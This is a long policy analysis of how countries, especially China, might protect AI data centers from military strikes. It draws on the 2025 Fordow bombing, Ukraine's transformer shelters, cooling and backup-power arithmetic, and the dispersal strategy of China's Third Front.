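If an operator bought $14 billion of chips with a five-year life and stored them for the two years it took to dig a cavern, it would waste $5.6 billion, more than the cavern itself would cost. A sensible operator would instead run those chips in a surface building and buy the next generation for the cavern. But its compute would then be exposed until the cavern was ready, and a rival might see a reason to strike before then.

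For China, which has too few chips to leave any idle, it makes more sense to build a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity underground than to bury everything. The underground halls could hold the chips it most needs for research, and the rest could stay above ground, protected by concrete and nets.

### Access, fire, water and rock

A gigawatt of GB200 systems would fill about 5,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. At 20 racks a day, replacing them all would take nine months. More entrances would speed this up, but each one is a weak point that an attacker could collapse. Parts also break every day in a cluster this size, so hundreds of people and a steady flow of spares have to pass through the same tunnels.

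Smoke has few ways out of a cavern, so a fire that would disable one hall at a surface site could force everyone out of an underground site. Fire compartments are therefore more important underground, and each needs its own ventilation and escape route. Batteries are best kept well away from the chips.

Groundwater seeps into most caverns, and closed cooling loops can burst. If the halls slope gently up from the entrance, water drains out by gravity. Halls below the entrance depend on pumps, which need power, so an attack on the power supply could flood them.

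Underground data centers are also harder to expand. Adding space would mean blasting rock near running servers, whereas an operator on the surface can put up another building next door. Underground operators would also have to guess how much power and cooling future racks will need, because widening a tunnel for bigger pipes is slow. For example, a cavern designed for racks of ordinary processors would not suit AI racks, which draw many times as much power.

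Few sites suit a gigawatt cavern, which needs a large body of strong, fairly dry rock, a city-sized power supply and somewhere outside to release nearly all that power as heat. The Emirates are mostly flat desert, with mountains only in parts of the north and northeast, according to The Straits Times. Halls inside a mountain would have to go in those areas, far from the original campus in Abu Dhabi. Norway and Guizhou both have mountains and hydropower close together, but Guizhou's limestone dissolves in water and has many natural caves and underground streams, so engineers would have to survey each hill carefully before digging.

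## Fordow as a test of deep burial

No country has bombed a data center deep inside a mountain, so the best evidence on deep burial comes from Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. In June 2025, the United States attacked it with the largest penetrating bombs in its arsenal.

### A backup plant in a mountain

Iran designed its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, for 50,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Fordow was meant to hold only 3,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog*. In an October 2009 letter quoted in The Washington Note's *IAEA Report on Qom Facility Out*, Iran called Fordow a "contingency enrichment plant". Other countries had threatened to attack Natanz, and Iran wanted to be able to keep enriching if they did.

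The letter says Iran's nuclear agency received the site in the second half of 2007, but the digging seems to have started earlier. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* dates the first work to between 2002 and 2004, with a second phase from 2006. Both accounts could be true, because the letter describes Fordow as one of several shelters that Iran had already prepared for various organizations.

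Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about the plant only on September 21, 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building it secretly for years. President Obama said its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful program, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). It was too small to fuel a power station but big enough to make material for bombs.

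The Pentagon began studying how to destroy Fordow the same year. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the work at a press conference transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). An officer from the agency that specializes in underground targets watched the Iranians dig, and over more than 15 years he and a colleague studied the rock, ventilation shafts, electrical systems and equipment going in and out. Israel may have had a closer look. Yossi Cohen, a former head of its foreign intelligence service, said "we toured" the site, according to the Israeli newspaper Maariv (2026).

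The mountain protected the centrifuges, but it did not keep the plant's layout secret. The attackers had years to find its weakest points.

### Rock, depth and repeated hits

A penetrating bomb has a thick steel case and a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb has buried itself. How deep the bomb goes depends mainly on its speed on impact, the strength of the ground and its weight relative to its width, with heavy, narrow bombs going deeper. Solid granite stops a bomb much sooner than soil or soft rock does, although cracks weaken the granite.

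The American GBU-57 weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes), of which about 5,000 pounds is the explosive warhead. It can reportedly go 60 meters into the ground, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) by CSIS, an American research group. The depth varies with the type of ground and would probably be much smaller in hard rock. CSIS puts Fordow at least 80 meters down, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) gives about 300 feet, or 90 meters. Even at its full reported depth, one bomb would have stopped 20 to 30 meters short.

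A second bomb that lands in the first one's crater can go deeper because it starts lower and passes through broken rock. Each further hit adds less depth as rubble falls back into the hole, and every bomb has to land almost exactly where the last one did.

A bomb can also do damage beyond the point where it stops. An explosion deep in rock passes far more of its energy into the ground than one at the surface, and the shock can break slabs off a chamber's ceiling. But as a rule of thumb, producing the same shock at twice the distance takes eight times as much explosive. Extra depth therefore gives the defender a lot of protection for the work involved, especially in a mountain, where a level tunnel gains cover as it runs further under the slope.

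A shock too weak to collapse the chamber may still wreck the machines inside. The rotor of a typical Iranian centrifuge spins about a thousand times a second, and a small jolt can destroy it by throwing it against its casing.

All of this assumes solid rock between the bomb and the chamber. A ventilation shaft already passes through that rock, and the blast can travel along it into the halls.

### Twelve bombs at two shafts

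On June 22, 2025, nine days into an Israeli bombing campaign, American B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. Caine said the bombers aimed six of the Fordow bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete a few days earlier. The first bomb at each shaft removed the cover, the next four went down the shaft, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier one failed.

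CSIS gives a slightly different account, in which later bombs fell into the craters of earlier ones above a shaft. In both accounts, the shafts gave the blast a path inside that 80 meters of solid rock would not have. The strike therefore doesn't show that the GBU-57 can break into a chamber that deep if no shaft leads to it.

Caine said most of the damage came from blast and air pressure moving through the tunnels. He based this on computer models and years of test explosions, since nobody could see inside. A bomb that explodes that deep leaves little trace on the surface, which is one reason estimates of the damage differed widely.

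### Competing damage estimates

The first American estimate to become public was also the most cautious. According to a leaked report described by CBS News (2025), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. Analysts wrote the report a day and a half after the attack to help commanders decide whether to strike again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, reading from it at a press conference, pointed out that the DIA had low confidence in the estimate and that a proper assessment would take weeks. The DIA also thought severe damage was likely.

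Hegseth then quoted more confident assessments. The CIA director, citing a reliable source, said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had made Fordow inoperable, and the head of the Israeli military described a setback of years. The passages Hegseth read from the two Israeli statements included no evidence, and the American and Israeli governments both had an interest in a successful attack. The head of the IAEA said the damage was enormous, but his inspectors had not returned to inspect it.

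David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, a private American research group, judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment program. In September, the institute used IAEA reports to count nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The inspectors had no access after the strikes, so the count probably reflects how many centrifuges the sites held beforehand.

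The more confident estimates have held up better for the enrichment plants. Iranian officials said the damage at Natanz and Fordow had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Satellite images showed no restoration work at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan more than a year after the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Iran may have held back for fear of another attack, so the lack of repairs is weak evidence of how bad the damage was.

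The DIA's caution looks more sensible for the nuclear program as a whole. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began and says it does not know where that uranium is now. Experts think Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it is processed further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

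By November 13, 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can say for certain how many of Fordow's centrifuges survived. But Iranian officials say enrichment stopped, even though Iran had built the plant so that enrichment could continue after an attack.

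### Iran's other tunnels and the 2026 war

The United States used a simpler method on the tunnels at Isfahan in June 2025. It hit the entrances with cruise missiles and did not attack the chambers, according to CSIS. Blocking the entrances can trap whatever is inside without a bomb that reaches it, but the defender can dig them out again. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium.

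Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA was due to inspect it on June 13, the day the bombing began, and never did. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the tunnels, but the IAEA doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on February 28, 2026. The IAEA's June report described damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor. Bombs could reach all of these parts of the program from the surface.

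Pickaxe Mountain, a newer tunnel complex 2 kilometers south of Natanz, was untouched in both wars. Iran began building it in 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked an above-ground centrifuge workshop. It is estimated to be 80 to 100 meters deep in granite, but CSIS warns that the estimates are based on the amount of rock removed, which doesn't show whether the tunnels run up, down or level. The entrances have U-shaped bends that weaken a blast before it reaches the interior. In 2026, Iran reinforced the entrances, and CSIS saw more activity on the roads than in any earlier year.

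Israel National News' *Israeli assessment* (2026) reported in July that Israel thought the United States could not destroy Pickaxe Mountain. Press TV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, made the same claim in November. Israel wanted the United States to take the threat seriously and Iran wanted to discourage an attack, so both had reasons to exaggerate. CSIS, which has less at stake, thinks that the complex would be difficult to destroy even with the GBU-57 and that the Pentagon might prefer to collapse its entrances.

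Pickaxe Mountain's survival is only limited evidence that deep burial protects a site. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) lists three obstacles to an attack: a lack of proof that nuclear work was going on inside, a depleted stock of bombs, and the need for planning accurate to within meters. Only the last two have much to do with burial. Israeli intelligence reportedly believed that Iran had moved centrifuges in during the fall of 2025, but CSIS could neither confirm nor rule this out. It also doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium, which would make it a less urgent target.

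The United States may also still attack Pickaxe Mountain. President Trump said in early November that American forces "might have to go after" the complex and could finish the job in an hour, according to *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). Late in the month, he raised the idea again without committing to it, according to Cedar News' *Trump floats strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

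### Centrifuges and AI chips

Fordow was easier to bury than an AI cluster would be. Even if each centrifuge used a kilowatt, which is a generous assumption, 3,000 centrifuges would draw 3 megawatts, enough to power about 20 of Nvidia's GB200 racks. A modest underground cluster of 300 megawatts would need 100 times as much power, and the cables and transformers to deliver it.

The heat also has to get out. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees Celsius, carrying away 300 megawatts takes about 7 cubic meters of water a second, or 25,000 cubic meters of air a second. The builders would almost certainly choose water, which could be an advantage because water pipes can bend and are much narrower than air shafts of the same cooling capacity. The cavern would still need openings to supply fresh air for its staff and to clear smoke, but these could be much smaller than shafts for air cooling, and they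 could also bend. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could still shut the site down by cutting its power or cooling.

Chips would probably withstand ground shock better than centrifuges because they have no moving parts. Engineers could mount the racks on springs, as they do with equipment in some military bunkers, and keep spare pumps and fans. Springs would not help against the kind of blast Caine described, which would wreck server racks as well as centrifuges. The best protection is to keep the shafts away from the halls and put heavy blast doors between them. A large cluster would also spread over kilometers of cavern, so a blast at one shaft might destroy only some of the halls.

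In both programs, the product is easier to save than the machines that make it. A single truck could carry 440 kilograms of uranium, and copying a model's weights is easier still. But after an attack, the saved uranium would help Iran more than old weights would help China. Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so a small number of surviving centrifuges could do the rest. A Chinese lab with the weights of its latest model would still need an enormous number of chips to train a better one.

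An enrichment plant can also run for months with little outside contact. An AI cluster can finish a training run that way if the data is already on site, but researchers constantly send it new experiments, and it can't serve users without a working link. If an attacker collapsed the tunnels and cut the cables, the chips might survive but be unusable for months.

China would also have more trouble replacing its losses than Iran, which makes its own centrifuges. If a cavern failed as Fordow did, China could lose several years' worth of chips.

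### What burial bought

Fordow operated under the threat of attack for well over a decade. When the Americans began studying it in 2009, they had no weapon that could destroy it, according to Caine, and it took them years and hundreds of test shots to develop one. The attack was also delayed because the United States was reluctant to start a war and because, for several years, a nuclear agreement limited what Iran could do at the site.

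China could not expect 15 years, because the GBU-57 already exists and the United States is working on better weapons. A Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that might go deeper, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026). *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) reported activity at a range in New Mexico that the military had used to prepare for Fordow. But a cluster needs protection for less time than an enrichment plant does. AI chips stay in use for about five years, so a cavern that held off an attack for that long would have protected one full set of chips.

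Burial also forced the United States to use scarce weapons. It dropped 12 of its largest bombs on one small plant, and only the B-2 can deliver them in combat. CSIS reported in 2026 that the Pentagon was still trying to restock. Using those bombs on Fordow may have helped protect Pickaxe Mountain for a while, because fewer were left to attack it.

At the same rate, five Chinese caverns with two exposed shafts each would take 60 bombs. The bombers would also have to get past the air defenses of a nuclear power, which, unlike Iran's, would not already have been under Israeli attack for nine days. The United States might instead collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan. That would be much cheaper, but it would leave most of the chips intact for China to dig out.

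## Protecting power, transformers and cooling

A data center inside a mountain still needs electricity from outside and somewhere to release its heat. The equipment for this is large, and much of it has to stand outdoors. A site has only a few of the biggest pieces, and some take years to replace. This makes the equipment the natural target for functional defeat, and damage to the power supply helped take Amazon's Gulf sites offline. But the equipment costs far less than the chips, so a trailing country can afford to protect it well if it starts early.

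### Years of waiting for a transformer

A large power transformer weighs hundreds of tonnes and contains tens of thousands of liters of oil, which insulates and cools it but can burn. It usually stands in the open because it gives off a lot of heat and heavy vehicles have to reach it. A one-gigawatt site might have only five of these transformers.

The average wait for a new transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By the second quarter of 2025, American buyers were waiting 128 weeks, as Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske report in *Mind the gap*. The wait was 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid and 44 weeks for switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control the current.

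The largest units take longer. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited an estimate of up to four years, and in November Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) said an order can take more than three years. Some components are also scarce. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, mentions two-year waits for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing.

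The wait for gas turbines is even longer. An executive at Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global in June 2026 that delivery times had reached five years and that order books were full through 2030. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was scheduling deliveries for 2031 (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). An operator who ordered a large turbine today might not receive it until the chips it was meant to power were wearing out.

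These waits are mostly for American buyers or the world market, and China can get transformers more easily. Many critical data center parts come mostly or only from China, according to a report by the security consultancy Gladstone AI that Perrigo describes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Gladstone worries that China would delay deliveries to the United States and keep the parts for itself. If it can do that, it can also supply its own damaged data centers first, which might shorten their wait from years to months. China has less control over large gas turbines, because the leading manufacturers are American, German and Japanese. Russia and the Emirates would have trouble getting either transformers or turbines.

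Spare transformers cost far less than leaving chips idle. A gigawatt of Nvidia racks costs about $14 billion and lasts about five years, so each week of downtime wastes about $54 million. A full set of five spares, at an assumed $10 million each, would pay for itself by preventing one week of downtime. Waiting 128 weeks for replacements would waste almost $7 billion.

Someone has to order the spares long before an attack, and perhaps before the site exists. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* shows the power capacity of the largest AI data center doubling every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, this capacity would grow about eightfold while an American buyer waited for one transformer. Standardizing on a few transformer designs would help, because a spare could then go to whichever site needed it.

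### Removing a gigawatt of heat

Water absorbs 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree Celsius it warms. A site that uses one gigawatt produces a million kilojoules of heat every second, so if the water warms by 10 degrees, the required flow is

1,000,000 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 24,000 kilograms, or 24 cubic meters, per second.

That flow would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. At 3 meters per second, it would need one pipe 3.2 meters in diameter to bring the water in and another to take it out. Ten pairs of one-meter pipes would carry about the same amount, and builders could run each pair through a separate tunnel so that a collapse in one would cut off a tenth of the cooling instead of all of it. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve the required flow, if the chips could tolerate the higher temperature.

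Removing the same heat with air would take about 83,000 cubic meters a second. Even with the air moving at 10 meters per second, the exhaust openings would have to cover 8,300 square meters, more than a soccer field, and the intakes would need the same area again. A buried site this large therefore has to send its heat out in water.

A river is the simplest option if it is big enough. Cooling would take 24 cubic meters of water a second, more than a third of the average flow of the Thames just above London, and return it 10 degrees warmer. To warm by no more than 1 degree overall, the river would need a flow of at least 240 cubic meters a second, which rules out most rivers, especially in a drought. The intake can be underwater, where it is harder to hit, but the pumps need a protected building and their own backup power.

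Sea water for cooling never runs out, and deep water stays cold in summer. Salt corrodes metal and sea life clogs pipes, so operators usually use a heat exchanger to pass heat from a clean inner loop to the sea water. For a trailing power, the larger drawback is that coastal sites are easier to reach from ships and submarines. Much of China's best mountain terrain is also far inland.

Cooling towers need much less water because they evaporate it. Each kilogram that evaporates carries away about 2,400 kilojoules, so removing a gigawatt of heat takes roughly 0.4 cubic meters of water a second, or 36,000 a day. The operator also has to drain and replace some water to stop salts from building up. A 5-hectare pond 5 meters deep would hold about a week's supply, enough to outlast many repairs to a water main. The towers are light structures that have to stay open to the air, so concrete can shield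 their pumps and pipes but can't enclose the towers.

Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, use almost no water. Fans blow outside air over thin pipes carrying the warm water. If each unit removes 2 megawatts, the site needs 500 of them, spread over a large area of roof or ground. Dry coolers work less well in hot weather, though this affects AI racks designed for warm water less than older servers. All 500 units are exposed, but losing ten would reduce cooling by only 2%, and spares are small enough to arrive by truck.

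Dry coolers therefore look like the best choice for most surface sites, and sea or lake water for a large cavern close to a sea or lake. Satellites can detect traces of the heat from either method.

Whichever cooling method an operator chooses, the pipes and pumps matter as much as the coolers. If one pumping station serves every hall, a single hit can stop the whole site. Operators can divide the cooling into blocks, each with its own pumps, pipes and coolers. If any ten of a gigawatt site's twelve blocks could carry the full cooling load, the site could lose two and keep running at full power. Valves between the blocks would let intact blocks support a damaged one, as long as the valves closed quickly enough to keep a burst pipe from draining the intact blocks too.

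A tank of cold water gives the operator some time to react. Cooling the full gigawatt for ten minutes takes about 14,000 cubic meters of water, which would fill a tank 30 meters across and 20 meters high. Ten minutes is enough time either to switch to another block or to save a checkpoint and shut down cleanly.

### Ukraine's concrete shelters

The best evidence on protecting electrical equipment comes from Ukraine, which started its protection program after Russian attacks caused a nationwide blackout in late 2022. According to Business Censor's *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), the grid operator Ukrenergo was responsible for protecting 63 substations and a state reconstruction agency for 22. Because a single substation can cover dozens of hectares, both organizations reserved heavy concrete for the autotransformers, the large units that link power lines of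 different voltages and are hardest to replace.

By October 2025, they had spent more than 40 billion hryvnias (about $950 million at 42 hryvnias to the dollar). Ukrenergo's second-level shelters, built to protect against drones, cost up to about $3 million each on average, but the reconstruction agency reportedly paid $5 to $12 million for the same kind of shelter. A parliamentary commission found that the agency's prices were three to four times the market rate.

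Efforts to build third-level protection, meant to stop a missile, have so far failed. The agency signed 22 contracts worth about $2.3 billion, five times the value of its 22 second-level contracts. Foreign partners saw no point in paying for so many copies of an untested design, and the government suspended most of the work in 2024. A year later, the builders had not finished any of the structures, so nobody knows whether one would survive a direct hit.

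Up to October 2025, the commission recorded only one case of a missile penetrating a finished second-level shelter and destroying the transformer inside. Several other transformers burned at sites with unfinished shelters. The earlier, lighter barriers also helped. Ukrenergo's head at the time said they saved at least half of the protected equipment in one series of attacks, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection*.

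In November 2026, energy minister Denys Shmyhal said that Ukraine had 235 second-level shelters and that a ballistic missile had hit a protected facility only once in six months (Ukrinform). Experts quoted in Dunina's *Иллюзия защиты* (2026) object that these shelters can't stop a ballistic missile. Both may be right, because Russia has had easier targets. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, says Russia no longer tries to break the concrete and instead aims at transformers protected only by sandbags and gabions.

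Nahorniak also says that only a third of Ukrenergo's large transformers are in concrete, according to Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026). Ukrenergo has 84 substations with two or three of these transformers each, or roughly 170 to 250 in total, so 235 shelters would cover nearly all of them. The minister's count therefore probably includes other companies' equipment. In January, he said that almost all substations had second-level protection, which could be true even if only one transformer at each was under concrete.

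Progress has also been uneven. None of the 26 shelters planned for energy sites in the Kyiv region was finished by mid-November. Dunina's *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) examines what happened to 1.8 billion hryvnias, about $40 million. According to bne IntelliNews, the substations serving Ukraine's nuclear plants remained largely unprotected because a kickback scheme had diverted money meant for them.

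Now that the biggest transformers are fairly well protected, Russia has turned to attacking the smaller equipment around them, which also takes a long time to replace, as Katola (2026) reports in *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs*. This equipment includes the relays that detect faults and trigger the circuit breakers. Ukrenergo has put relay buildings underground at three substations, and Nahorniak says they have worked well, but the other 81 substations have none. The company is also building "Level II-plus" protection, which covers the main control equipment as well as the transformers.

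Ukraine's grid is still taking heavy losses. Between September and the end of October 2026, Russia made more than 350 strikes and hit over 800 pieces of equipment at substations and power plants, according to LB.ua's *Шмигаль: Росія з вересня уразила понад 800 одиниць енергообладнання* (2026). About 350 of those pieces were beyond repair. About 20,000 people are working on repairs, using more than 8,000 tonnes of equipment from reserve depots. Shmyhal credits this effort and the shelters with cutting repair times from months to days. It is hard to separate the effects of the repair effort and the shelters, and repair crews would be of little use without parts.

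A data center would be much easier to protect than Ukraine's grid. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, can't afford to bury its nearly 100 key substations at tens of millions of dollars each, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*, but the owner of a gigawatt site has to protect only one or two. Shelters for five transformers would cost about $15 million at Ukrenergo's prices. An underground substation for a site this large would cost perhaps $100 million, which is under half a percent of the cost of the buildings and chips. The design has to protect the switchgear, relays and cable ends from the start, and it has to let out heat, since a large transformer gives off around a megawatt at full load.

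Even a data center with a perfectly protected substation could lose power if the grid outside the site fails. Ukraine's Khmelnytskyi and Rivne nuclear plants, for example, are producing less than they could, which Nahorniak blames on the grid's poor protection.

### Backup power and spare parts

ChinaTalk's figures for an American site, scaled up to one gigawatt, come to about $24 billion for construction and Nvidia racks. The table compares the costs of the main safeguards with that total. These costs are rough assumptions at American prices, including $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, $800 per kilowatt for diesel generators and $2,500 per kilowatt for a gas plant. Most would probably be lower in China.

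| Safeguard for a 1-gigawatt site | How long it keeps the site running | Added cost | Share of $24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batteries | 4 hours | $800 million | 3% |
| Diesel generators and fuel tanks | 2 days, longer with deliveries | $800 million | 3% |
| Second grid connection, 50 km long | Indefinitely, if the wider grid works | $250 million | 1% |
| On-site gas plant | As long as gas arrives | $2.5 billion | 10% |
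| On-site nuclear reactor | About 18 months between refuelings | $3 billion in China, over $10 billion in the US | 13% to over 40% |
| Five spare transformers | No power, but repairs take weeks instead of years | $50 million | 0.2% |
| Twelve cooling blocks where ten are enough | Indefinitely, after losing up to two | $400 million | 2% |

Batteries are good for short interruptions. A few minutes of power is enough for a training run to save a checkpoint, and four hours would cover many ordinary grid faults. But enough batteries for a full day would cost $4.8 billion, so generators that burn fuel make more sense for longer outages.

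Diesel generators supplying a gigawatt burn about 6 million liters a day. Delivering that much fuel takes 200 tanker trucks, and an attacker might also damage the roads or the fuel depots. At a dollar a liter, the fuel costs $6 million a day, which is less than the almost $8 million a day wasted if the chips sit idle. A site normally has hundreds of generators, so it can lose several and keep most of its power, provided they are not all in one row beside a single fuel tank.

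A gas plant could power the site permanently, but it would depend on a pipeline unless the operator stored fuel. A large tank of liquefied natural gas holds about three weeks' supply, but it would be another hazard to defend. The plant would also be hard to shelter. According to Business Censor, the head of Ukraine's reconstruction agency said that enclosing a large thermal power plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over Chornobyl. Fifty small gas engines in separate buildings would be safer than two big turbines, and they are usually quicker to buy.

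A reactor solves the fuel problem better than anything else, but it takes at least five years to build, even in China. It also turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a one-gigawatt reactor would produce another 2 gigawatts of waste heat. Cooling the reactor and the data center together would take 72 cubic meters of water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. Fear of a radiation leak might discourage a leading rival from bombing the site, but the reactor would also make an accident or a stray missile much worse.

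A second grid connection is cheap and needs no fuel, but its value depends on where the two lines come from. If both lead back to the same large substation 100 kilometers away, an attack there cuts off both, and the second line protects against little more than a fallen tower. Planners have to check that the lines trace back to separate power plants.

Spare parts are the best value in the table, and Ukraine's experience suggests stocking other equipment as well as transformers. In October 2026, Shmyhal told Ukrenergo to build up reserves of equipment and simplify construction of its shelters, according to RBC-Ukraine. A data center's reserve should include bushings, circuit breakers, relays, pumps and a few dozen dry coolers. It should be far enough from the site that the same attack doesn't destroy the spares, and near a railway or a road strong enough to carry a transformer. Installing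 a spare transformer still takes weeks, because crews have to clear the debris, fill the transformer with oil and test it.

Backup for a whole gigawatt site is hard to justify if a government only needs to keep 300 megawatts of research running in an emergency. Two weeks of diesel for 300 megawatts is about 25,000 cubic meters, which would fit in a cavern 20 meters wide, 10 meters high and 125 meters long. The generators need a lot of air and must release exhaust, so it would be better to house them in several concrete buildings on the surface, with buried pipes to the fuel.

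## Spreading sites across a country: China's Third Front

Shelters and spare parts protect individual sites, but a country that disperses its sites accepts that it will lose some. China dispersed much of its heavy industry between 1964 and 1980, spending about 40% of its national construction budget on the Third Front, a secret program that built factories and railways in remote mountains.

### The arithmetic of dispersal

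Suppose a country divides its compute equally among a number of sites, and an attacker knocks some of them out. The share of compute that survives is

1 − (sites lost ÷ total sites).

The table shows the result for an attacker who can knock out six sites. The last column uses Parrack's rough estimate that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

| Equal sites | Compute left after losing six | Research speed left |
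|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 50% |
| 12 | 50% | 71% |
| 24 | 75% | 87% |
| 60 | 90% | 95% |

If a rival can destroy six sites, spreading a country's compute evenly over 12 sites instead of 6 saves half of it. Expanding from 24 sites to 60 saves only another 15% of the total, and the country has to build, staff and guard 36 more sites. The right number depends on how many sites the attacker can destroy, and 24 would be too few against a rival who could knock out 30.

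The sites also have to hold roughly equal amounts of compute. If one campus holds half the compute and 23 small sites share the rest equally, an attacker who can hit six sites will hit the campus and five of the small ones. That leaves 39% of the compute, compared with 75% if all 24 sites were equal.

Shared equipment can undo the benefit of having more sites. If 24 sites draw their power from eight substations, three to each, an attacker who destroys six substations shuts down 18 sites. That leaves 25% of the compute running, the same as if the country had built eight sites and lost six. The chips at the 18 sites would be intact, so the country would lose working time instead of hardware. A shared fiber route is a similar weakness, because researchers can't send new experiments to a site they can't reach.

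A shared chip supplier limits how fast the country can replace lost compute, though it doesn't change how much survives. Shared software may be the worst weakness, because if every site installs the same corrupted update, 24 sites are no safer than one. Dispersal therefore gives little protection against the covert sabotage that a leading rival would probably try first.

Dispersal makes air defense harder, because a country can usually protect only a few places well. Suppose an attacker has six weapons, each able to knock out a whole site if it gets through. If the defender spreads its compute evenly across 24 undefended sites, 75% of it would survive. If the defender instead builds three large campuses with good air defenses, each campus faces two weapons. Defenses that stop 90% of weapons would give each campus an 81% chance of surviving, which is slightly better than dispersal, but defenses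 that stop only half would give it a 25% chance. Concentration therefore makes sense only for a government that is very sure of its air defenses. The United Arab Emirates began to reconsider its giant campus after Iranian drones got through.

### The fears of 1964

In April 1964, China's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry was in 14 big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. The historian Covell Meyskens traces the Third Front to this report in *Mao's Third Front* (2020). The United States had military bases from South Korea to the Philippines. The Soviet Union, until recently an ally, had stationed hundreds of thousands of troops near China's northern border. China did not test its first atomic bomb until October.

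Mao Zedong proposed dividing China into three zones. The First Front was the coast, the Second Front lay behind it, and the Third Front was the mountainous interior. The interior would get its own steel, coal, machinery and weapons industries, so that the country could keep fighting if it lost the coast. Each province nearer the coast was also to build a smaller arms base in its own hills.

Deng Xiaoping and other leaders had been planning to spend the money on farming, consumer goods and coastal industry. The country was still recovering from the Great Leap Forward, an earlier industrial campaign that led to a famine in which around 30 million people died. The leaders fully backed Mao's plan only in August, when the United States bombed North Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

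Scholars disagree about how willingly China's leaders backed the Third Front. The economist Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), the first serious study of the program, wrote that it had broad support among them. Meyskens argues that Mao used the foreign threat to overcome his colleagues' resistance while he was also trying to weaken them. If Meyskens is right, the program's size is a poor guide to how much danger China faced, and the same caution applies to any government that asks for a huge protection budget today.

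### What China built

The official rule was that plants should be "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves" (translation from Fan and Zou 2017, *Industrialization from Scratch*, an early draft of their economic study). Planners first chose a site in western Hunan for the No. 2 Auto Works, a truck factory, because it was near mountains and a railway under construction. They then worried that the valleys weren't steep enough and moved the project to Shiyan in Hubei.

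Construction came in two waves. The first, from 1964 to 1966, concentrated on the southwest, where the Americans seemed the bigger threat. It included the steel town of Panzhihua, the coal mines of Liupanshui, a weapons complex around Chongqing, and railways linking the provincial capitals. The Cultural Revolution interrupted the work in late 1966. Border clashes with the Soviet Union set off the second wave in 1969, with hundreds of new projects in central and northwestern China.

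By 1980, China had built more than 1,000 projects. According to Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign*, about 15 million people had worked on them, most of them from the countryside. The government also moved nearly 400 enterprises inland from coastal cities and built more than 8,000 kilometers of railway in the west, including ten lines between provinces.

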